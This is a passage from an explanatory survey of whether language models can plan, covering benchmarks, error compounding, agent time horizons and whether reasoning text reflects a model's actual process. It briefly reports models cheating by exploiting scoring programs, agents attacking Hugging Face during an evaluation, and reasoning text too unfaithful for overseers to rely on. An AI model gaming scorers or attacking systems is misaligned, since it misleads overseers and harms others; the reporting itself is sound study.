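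Gemini often recognized domains despite the renaming, but nothing in the scores suggests that this helped it much. Its reasoning text shows that it consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and it might then have used what it had learned about them in training. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid and the rules for pushing, even though every name was a random string. It never identified the other four domains. If recognition had been raising its scores on renamed tasks, renaming should have lowered its scores more in those four. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. However, it may have recognized some domains without writing so.

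The plans were also much longer than any that earlier models had managed. Several had more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan with 1,729. A model that got one action in 1,000 wrong would complete a plan of that length less than a fifth of the time. GPT-5's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models inevitably break down after about a hundred moves. However, a single success does not establish its error rate, and elevator problems are forgiving because one passenger's trip rarely interferes with another's.

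Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a plan was valid. They say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan.

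### GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on PlanBench

The newest PlanBench scores are less consistent. In an update to their 2025 paper, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench domains. They tested each model alone, and then as part of a system in which the model translates the English problem into PDDL, a classical planner solves it, and the model corrects the translation if something goes wrong.

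| Domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Obfuscated deceptive Logistics | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

If the figures are right, Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, has nearly solved the renamed problems that every ordinary model failed on in 2024. GPT-5.4 averaged only 28%, but GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77% on the same four domains. A plausible explanation is that GPT-5.4 answered with little or no reasoning. If so, its low scores reflect that setting more than the model's ability.

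The scores throughout the table may be unreliable. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini mark each answer by comparing it with a reference solution, rather than using a plan checker. When it marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the PlanBench scores varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. That is too little to explain the gap between the two models, but a judge of this kind may also reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference, or accept a plan with a subtle mistake. The paper also describes three runs of 50 problems each, so the average scores can only be multiples of two-thirds of a percentage point. None of Gemini's four unrounded solo scores is such a multiple, so its runs must have differed from that description.

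The same paper has firmer evidence that long tasks remain difficult. GPT-5 solved 34% of Sokoban puzzles with a very long corridor, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 76%. Like Apple's largest puzzles, these are hard because of their length.

Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo proposal needed someone to write down the rules of each domain. In the tests with a planner, GPT-5.4 wrote the rules itself and the planner used them to find a plan, although PlanBench makes writing the rules fairly easy because it describes every action and precondition in English.

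### Which of the older claims survive

People still cite old results as if they described current models. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues opened their paper by citing a finding that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, which were harder than most of those used to support the early claims.

The tests refute the strongest claim, that no language model can find valid plans by itself, and the prediction that renaming will always bring scores down to almost zero. A defender could say that reasoning models are a different kind of system, as Kambhampati's group did in 2024. That preserves the claim about ordinary models, but the claim then no longer covers the systems that companies are building. Scores alone can't show whether reasoning models search for plans or have learned to imitate the search.

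Other claims hold in a narrower form. Models that answer straight away still plan poorly on hard problems, as GPT-4.1's results show. The collapse in accuracy that Apple's paper reported was real for early-2025 models working without tools, but it was not the general limit that the paper suggested.

Three of the critics' points still stand:

- **No guarantee of correctness.** Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition tasks, and a plan from a language model still needs checking.
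- **High cost.** A classical planner does the same work with a tiny fraction of the computing power once it has a formal description of the problem.
- **Weaker results on renamed tasks.** The loss is now small for the best model but large for others, so familiar words still help.

None of these points supports premise 2, the claim that language models cannot plan. People's plans also come without a guarantee, take far longer to make than a computer would need, and turn out better when the problem is described in familiar terms.

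## Can AI agents carry out long tasks?

In the competition problems, a model only had to write a plan. An agent also has to carry it out, and a task that takes a person a week may involve hundreds of decisions. LeCun gave a short mathematical argument that language models would fail at tasks that long.

### How errors compound

The trade publication PPC Land reports that LeCun presented the argument at a New York University seminar, on slides that called autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, "doomed". He assumed that each token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that an answer that leaves this set never returns. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He argued that training can reduce $e$ but not eliminate it.

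The same reasoning applies to an agent's actions. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and a single failure ruins the task, then all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. This chance falls to a given level $s$ when

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If an agent completes each step with probability $p = 0.99$, its chance of completing every step falls to one half after about 69 steps. At $p = 0.999$, it takes about 693 steps to fall that far.

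One reply to LeCun uses the same formula. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that once accuracy is already high, a small improvement per step makes much longer tasks possible. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Under LeCun's assumptions, any error rate above zero will ruin a long enough task. But real tasks have a finite length, so the argument can't rule out a particular task until someone measures the error rate.

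Another reply challenges the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but says that researchers have to test whether errors are independent and permanent. An agent that runs its code, sees it crash and fixes the bug has recovered from an error. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, so its chance of success falls to one half after about 693 steps instead of 69, not counting repair steps. LeCun himself said in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

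Giving up independence doesn't necessarily help agents, though, because one mistake may also make the next one more likely.

### Adding up numbers

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter English words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −5, the total after both words is 7. The list of words serves as the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

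The researchers first ran open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without a reasoning phase. All but the smallest got the first total right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have had about an even chance of getting through 69. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

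To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong. The more totals were wrong, the worse the models did on turn 100. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. A plausible explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so after a series of mistakes another mistake is likely. Very large models handled a long record well if it had no errors, but they still did worse when it had some. So in ordinary language models the steps were not independent, which made long tasks harder than LeCun's formula implies.

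Turning on reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier totals were all right or all wrong. This may be because they were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Leaving their earlier reasoning out of the record may also have helped them treat each turn as a fresh problem.

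In another experiment, the models received a list of words all at once and had to give the total in a single answer. The table shows the longest lists on which they were right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Words in the list |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly | 6 or fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent and permanent, its result would mean about one error in every 9,750 additions. That is strong evidence that a language model can get through a long sequence of steps. But the task is much easier than real work in that the model never has to choose what to do. The order of the words doesn't matter either, so a model can split the list into parts and add them separately. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world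 tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including simulated online shopping.

### Planning a trip

In *TravelPlanner* (2024), an agent receives a request for a trip of several days, looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and chooses among them to write an itinerary. The benchmark has 1,225 requests and nearly four million records to search. An itinerary counts as a success only if it meets every condition in the request, such as the budget, and every common-sense condition, such as using only hotels in the records and not eating at the same restaurant twice.

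When the benchmark came out, GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 0.6% of the requests, and the other language models succeeded on none. Some agents repeated the same action until the testing program stopped them. People often cited the 0.6% as evidence that language models couldn't plan in realistic settings, but the score doesn't count partial success. A small model in a later study passed 77% of the individual common-sense checks, but only a third of its itineraries passed all of them, and only 20% met every condition of both kinds.

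Later scores were far higher, and most of the gains came from software around the model or from training on the task. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview alone solved 10%, even with all the necessary information. In Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo setup, where external critics check each plan, it solved 65%. Hao and colleagues had a language model translate each request into code for a constraint solver, a program that finds a solution if one exists. This combination reached 93.9% on the 1,000 test requests, which seems to be the best published result on the test set.

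*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (April 2026) describes a system that scored about as well without handing the whole problem to a solver. The system divides a trip into transportation, meals, attractions and accommodation. A language model plans each part separately, and the system checks whether the parts fit together and stay within the budget. If they don't, it records the failed combination and has the model revise its plans. The system solved 91.7% of the 180 requests in the validation set when it had to look up information itself, and 94.4% when it already had the information. Most of this improvement came from organizing the work so that the model never had to handle every condition at once.

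Training also helps a great deal. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 0.1% of the test requests. Training it on 1,198 successful examples from a larger model raised this to 19.7%, and reinforcement learning on 1,000 invented requests then raised it to 62.8%. Kimi K2.5, a leading general model, scored below 15%. The small model evidently had the capacity for the task and lacked only training.

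However, the trained skill was partly specific to trip planning. The version that scored 62.8% got worse at answering factual questions with a search tool, falling from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7% after. A version trained with a different reward scored 58.9% on trip planning without this loss.

Strong general models can still make basic mistakes. In examples from *Planner-R1* (2025), GPT-5 wrote travel plans that repeated a restaurant, failed to return travelers to their home city and included hotels that it had made up. The rules it broke are easy to understand, but a long itinerary gives the model many chances to break one.

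A newer test, *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to show little improvement. It gave 15 agents 533 solvable requests and used a program to mark nine aspects of each itinerary. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.6, got everything right on 46.2% of the requests, and the median agent on 6.6%.

But GPT-5.6 failed mostly because it missed needs that the requests didn't state. Many requests involved a type of traveler, such as elderly people or a family with children, and the program checked for a fixed list of facilities that each type needs, which the request didn't include. GPT-5.6 met these unstated needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but it passed each of the other aspects at least 86.7% of the time. Its overall score therefore mostly reflects how well it guessed what travelers want, and much less how well it fitted many steps together. The weakest agents also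 failed at fitting steps together, and one of them planned days with too little time for travel on 93.8% of the requests.

### METR's time horizons

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing different kinds of work, because one step might be a single addition or an entire flight search. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR has people attempt a set of tasks, most of them in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time $t$:

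$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the agent's 50% *time horizon*. When $t = h$, the formula gives one half, so an agent with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The agent may be much faster or slower than the person.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
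|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from January 2026. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, horizons grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. If errors compounded at a constant rate per minute of human work, that growth would require the error rate to fall about 200-fold.

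The exact numbers depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons, based on models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. At the newer rate, horizons grow about sevenfold in a year.

METR also has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. In its May 2026 update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, so the entry for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust. Models also sometimes cheat, such as by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and a model's horizon can depend on how METR scores those attempts.

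Horizons are also much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Before the correction, METR's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% success and 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was therefore about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. If errors compounded at a constant rate, it would have been about a third, since $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$.

Opus 4.6 failed a fair number of tasks that take a person an hour or two, yet it completed about half of those that take a full day. Its success must have depended heavily on the kind of task, not just the length. This makes $p^n$ a poor description of how agents perform across METR's tasks, although errors might still compound within any one of them. An agent with a long 50% horizon can also be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

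### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, tests whether an agent can explore and plan in an unfamiliar setting. The agent has to discover the rules of small games by playing them. People can solve all of the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that by September the model had scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in another. A *harness* is the program that shows the model what is happening and carries out its actions. The second harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the record of the game available to it. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models' scores.

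Like the travel results, this gap shows how much performance on a long task depends on the software around the model. The lower score is a better measure of how the model performs in a setup shared by every company's models, while the higher score better reflects what a developer can get from it. Either score would have been startling six months earlier.

Agents can also carry out tasks with many steps in the real world. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face over about three days.

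### Early mistakes and repeated actions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents fail on long tasks because a model that reasons step by step picks whatever action looks best at the moment. Stacking A on B too early in the three-block problem is a mistake of this kind.

In some environments, an agent that always takes the action with the best immediate score provably earns nothing, while another choice would have earned an arbitrarily large reward. Considering several sequences of actions at once doesn't solve this if the agent still ranks them by their immediate scores. Looking just one step ahead solves it in some environments.

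Wang and colleagues tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links between facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Some first moves looked attractive but led away from the answer. The study compared agents that chose one step at a time with agents that used FLARE, the researchers' own method, which simulates several possible futures before every action.

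| | One step at a time | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| Fell for a trap on the first move | 55.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 29.7% |

The low recovery rate bears directly on the second reply to LeCun. These agents could in principle have repaired their mistakes but almost never did. Even with FLARE, they failed to recover about 70% of the time.

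The proof shows less than the paper's title suggests, because it covers the worst case and assumes nothing about how good the agent's scores are. An agent that chooses one step at a time can still plan perfectly if its scores already reflect what will happen later. For example, Gupta and Nau's Blocksworld method always produces a valid plan without simulating the future.

The main experiments also used ordinary language models from the Llama and GPT-4o families. In a separate test with simulated household tasks, an agent that worked step by step succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. The study gives good evidence that ordinary language models make early mistakes and rarely recover, but its results also suggest that reasoning models can get much of FLARE's benefit from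 training.

Some newer agents also get stuck. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), where agents plan trips for several people, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max had 13 to 27% of their runs end because they kept repeating the same tool calls. This happened only in models that did not write out explicit reasoning. Four other models, including the much smaller Qwen3-4B, almost always finished with a valid plan. A newer or larger model is therefore not always better at keeping track of a long task.

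### Research without help

Real research is harder to score than METR's tasks because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the agents evidently didn't fail because of an inability to keep working through a long series of steps.

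OpenAI's own figures also show that agents still need help. In September 2026, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The success rate without human help must therefore have been less than half the reported rate. The agents in METR's tests, by contrast, work alone on tasks with a clear goal and a fixed way of scoring the result, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon on those tasks may still be unable to do a day of research without someone to correct it.

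## Are the newer models planning or imitating plans?

A plan checker can show whether a system produces valid plans for problems it has never seen, but not whether the system planned, because two systems that work in completely different ways can produce the same plan. The system may have worked out what its actions would lead to and chosen among alternatives, or it may have put together text that resembles plans it has seen. For a reasoning model, the obvious place to look for evidence of which it did is the text it writes before it answers.

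### Is the intermediate text a record of thought?

Since 2025, Kambhampati's group has argued that the text a reasoning model writes before its answer should not be treated as a record of its thinking. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) discuss the "aha" that DeepSeek's R1 sometimes writes, which its developers presented as a moment of sudden insight. A model that has learned from human writing may produce such phrases whether or not anything like insight occurs inside it. Training usually rewards only the final answer, not the accuracy of the text before it.

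Their claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They agree that the text helps the model but deny that users can rely on it to see how the model reached its answer. Their claim also excludes the commands that an agent sends to its tools, because those have a definite meaning outside the model.

Their main evidence comes from mazes. In ordinary English, nobody can say exactly what counts as a correct line of reasoning, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a task in which a program can check every line. Each maze was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the model had to give a path from start to goal. The researchers first solved the mazes with A\*, a classical search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the cell $n$ with the lowest

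$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ estimates the number still to go. The researchers wrote out each search as text, with one entry whenever A\* added a cell to the list and another whenever it finished with one. They call this record a trace.

They then trained small models, each with about 380 million parameters, from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models were trained only on mazes and their correct paths. For others, the training data also included the correct trace between the maze and the path. For a third group, that trace came from a different maze, but the path was still correct for the original one. The table shows how many of 1,000 new mazes, of the same kind as those used in training, each model solved.

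| Training examples | Mazes without loops | Mazes with randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | not reported |
| Correct trace, then path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Trace from another maze, then path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on irrelevant traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as the others. They also did better on cave-like mazes, which no model had trained on. Among the models trained on mazes with random walls, the one trained on irrelevant traces solved 95.4% of the cave-like mazes, compared with 62.1% for the one trained on correct traces.

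The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths regardless of the traces. The loop-free model with irrelevant traces reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for its counterpart with correct traces. The random-wall model with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Models trained on a mix of correct and irrelevant traces scored lower than models trained on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it matters more for traces to follow a consistent pattern than to be correct. Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar result for larger, ready-made Llama and Qwen models, which answered questions better after training on wrong intermediate steps than on right ones.

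These experiments are good evidence that the text can help without being correct, but weaker evidence that correct text plays no part in finding the answer. When the loop-free model with correct traces solved a familiar maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, even though a single wrong entry makes a whole trace invalid. The link was weaker on harder problems. In a version with fewer training examples, the model's accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, and the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 87.9% to 51.8%.

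### Where the path came from

A maze without loops has only one direct route from start to goal. The model with irrelevant traces found this route in 83% of mazes it had never seen. It can't have read the route off its own text, which was about some other maze, and it could hardly have guessed it, so the network must have worked out the route in its internal activity. One plausible reason the irrelevant text helped is that each extra word gives the network another round of computation before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 study from New York University with a similar result, in which strings of dots could replace readable reasoning.

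The maze experiments show that a readable trace isn't necessary for solving the problem, but they don't show how the network solves it. They also don't show that the network lacks the ability, since the models with meaningless traces were often the best at finding paths.

In a July 2026 interview with Quanta, Kambhampati called the models' intermediate text "mumblings" and compared it to muttering to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful. He still describes what the models do as approximate retrieval, but he now places it between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He thinks the models mostly absorb enough examples of an algorithm's steps to stitch together a plausible answer, rather than learning the algorithm itself. He doesn't deny that this can work very well. He said "We are in wondrous times"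 when Quanta asked him about an OpenAI model that had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could check this because the company had released its chain of thought. OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary. Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw chains of thought either, so outsiders can't repeat the maze analysis on the strongest models. All the researchers Quanta interviewed acknowledged that findings from smaller models may not apply to the newest ones.

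Mitchell largely agrees with Kambhampati about the intermediate text but is more neutral on whether the models can plan. She told Quanta that the extra text improves results, that it isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and that you can remove a lot of it without harm. She still cares about the process, because a right answer reached for the wrong reason is harder to trust. Kambhampati's group found that people who saw a model's intermediate text, or a summary of it, became more willing to accept its answers, including the wrong ones. Anyone who hoped to catch a model making a harmful plan by reading what it wrote would face the same problem.

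### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can also look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model without a reasoning phase. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognizable idea, such as a particular word or a rhyme sound.

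In one experiment, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude, which produces one word at a time, to start the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

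To test whether these features affected the line, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break. Claude then ended the line in "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also suppressed both rhymes and added a feature for "green" from another poem, which made "green" the likely ending. The same change had no effect at any other point in the text. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end in that word 70% of the time. For example, a line about books stacked to the ceiling became "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green."

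The intervention provides much stronger evidence than a correlation would, because changing the ending Claude had represented in advance also changed the words leading up to it. However, Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined, and they can't say whether Claude improvised the rest or their tools missed something. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The plan was also only a single word, chosen about half a dozen words ahead. That is far from finding a sequence of 20 actions in which none spoils another, but it disproves the common assumption that a system can't aim at a later word if it writes one word at a time.

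The same study includes an example that supports Kambhampati's point about text. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the one. That explanation was wrong, but the network had still calculated the answer.

### A definition that can fail

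Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the rhyme experiment into a general test. By their definition, a model is planning for a later word if it meets two conditions:

- At some earlier point, an internal feature encodes the later word.
- Suppressing that feature changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the text.

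If the feature affects the text only just before the word appears, they call it improvisation.

They gave the couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. Cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") combined only at the last word. Gemma therefore improvised its line, which rhymes about as well as the one Claude had aimed at from the start.

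Gemma sometimes planned when it wrote short programs. Of 60 tasks that it solved, Nainani and colleagues classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the rest. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" near the end of the line because positions are numbered from zero. Gemma encoded the "1" when it wrote a comma several words earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature encoding the "1", Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

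Some plans were bad. The version of Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one of its failures, it was planning toward two formulas at once and wrote the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the minus sign in the wrong formula, it wrote the right one.

This definition is useful because a model can fail to meet it, but it covers only plans that show up as one particular future word. A model might represent a goal that it could reach in several ways, and the test would miss it. The definition also doesn't test whether the model considered alternatives and predicted their results, as a classical planner does.

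Both studies tested models without a reasoning phase. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) examined what reasoning training adds, though on math problems rather than planning. They sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. Then they had the original model write the solutions and used the reasoning model only to decide when to nudge it toward one of these steps. When the reasoning model had learned to reason purely by reinforcement learning, nudging 5 to 12% of the words closed about 76% of the gap in scores between the two models. Nudging closed only 11% of the gap when the reasoning model had learned by copying another model's reasoning.

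Reinforcement learning therefore seems mostly to teach a model when to use steps it could already take. This fits Kambhampati's remark to Quanta that reasoning models contain "no extra magic", but it fits less well with the comparison to mumbling, because taking the right kind of step at the right moment made a large difference.

### How close do Gemini's plans come to the shortest?

The length of a plan can also give some information about how a system found it. A system that stumbles toward the goal will usually waste moves. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems in which it had to dig certain blocks out of their towers and stack them. Most of the problems had at most one needed block per tower, so the researchers could calculate the length of the shortest plan directly.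 If there are $k$ needed blocks, and $d(b)$ blocks sit on top of block $b$, the shortest plan has

$$C = 2\sum_b d(b) + 2(k-1)$$

actions. In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks sat on the first and three on the second, so the solver had to move ten blocks to the table and then make one more move, for a total of 22 actions.

Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini tracked the shortest possible plan length "with near-perfect precision", even on problems that needed more than 100 blocks. LAMA, a classical planner, had difficulty at about 25. But their more detailed figures don't support that claim about Gemini. As the number of needed blocks grew, Gemini produced a valid plan for about 58% of the problems in the series and a shortest plan for only 21%. So nearly two-thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary, though perhaps not by much.

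These problems were also easier than they look. With one needed block per tower, the deadlocks that Gupta and Nau described can't arise, and clearing each needed block before building the new tower from the bottom gives a shortest plan. LAMA was searching without this method, while Gemini apparently used it. When the researchers put two needed blocks in each tower, the method no longer guaranteed a shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58% of these problems but found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues infer that Gemini had learned an efficient strategy for the simple case and fell back on a wasteful one when it didn't apply.

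The researchers consider whether Gemini found its plans by working through the problem step by step in its intermediate text, or by forming something like an internal map of the towers and reading the answer off it. They favor the step-by-step account because Gemini wrote about 47 tokens of intermediate text for every action in the shortest plan, and summaries of that text listed the blocks above each target in order.

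That evidence is suggestive at best. A model that merely drafted the plan before giving it would also write more for longer plans. In the maze experiments, trace length rose almost perfectly in line with difficulty for familiar mazes but was unrelated to difficulty for unfamiliar ones. Bohnet and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that they can't rule out that the model was repeating a fixed pattern, such as "unstack everything".

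In their most useful test, they disguised the problem by turning the towers into a graph, with the table as its root and each block as a node, and replacing the usual actions with instructions to detach and attach nodes. Gemini still solved large problems, although it began to fail at about 90 needed blocks and failed consistently above 150. Its success therefore didn't depend on the vocabulary of blocks and stacking. But this disguise was much less confusing than Mystery Blocksworld's, because words like "root", "leaf" and "detach" describe the new problem accurately and are familiar from computer science.

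### Following steps and surveying possibilities

Planning may also consist of more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, a study from July, gave 1,040 questions of eight kinds to open models from three families, with up to 27 billion parameters. They then asked what pattern of underlying abilities would best explain which models got which questions right. The model that fitted best had two abilities, and a question needed both of them:

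$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the strengths of a model's two abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's demands on them, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the factors were 0.95 and 0.3, the model would be right less than 29% of the time.

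Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. *Operational reasoning* covers questions about single steps, such as what an action would change. *Structural enumeration* covers questions about everything that could happen, such as whether any sequence of actions could make a certain fact true. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but hardly affected structural enumeration. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-27B scored 93% on validating plans and 76% on predicting the next state, but 57% on judging whether a state was reachable and 7% on identifying which actions could ever become possible.

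When the researchers gave the model a full list of what was reachable, its score on questions about reachable states rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly or searched it badly. So the model could make some use of a list that it couldn't produce itself. But a full list didn't improve its score on questions about facts that every successful plan must make true at some point, so the lack of a list can't be the whole explanation for its errors.

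A system with only operational reasoning could do well wherever a recipe exists, as in most of Bohnet and colleagues' problems. It would have trouble where an early move can make the goal unreachable, and it would be poor at recognizing impossible problems. OpenAI's o1-preview had this last weakness in 2024. It is unclear whether the strongest current models still have it, because Huang and colleagues didn't test them.

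### Why the process matters for risk

A valid plan has the same effects however the system arrived at it. Suppose one system finds a way into a company's network by searching through possible attacks, and another does so by combining attacks it has read about. If every step works, the company loses control of its network either way. How a system plans matters for judging the danger only if it helps predict where the system's plans will fail.

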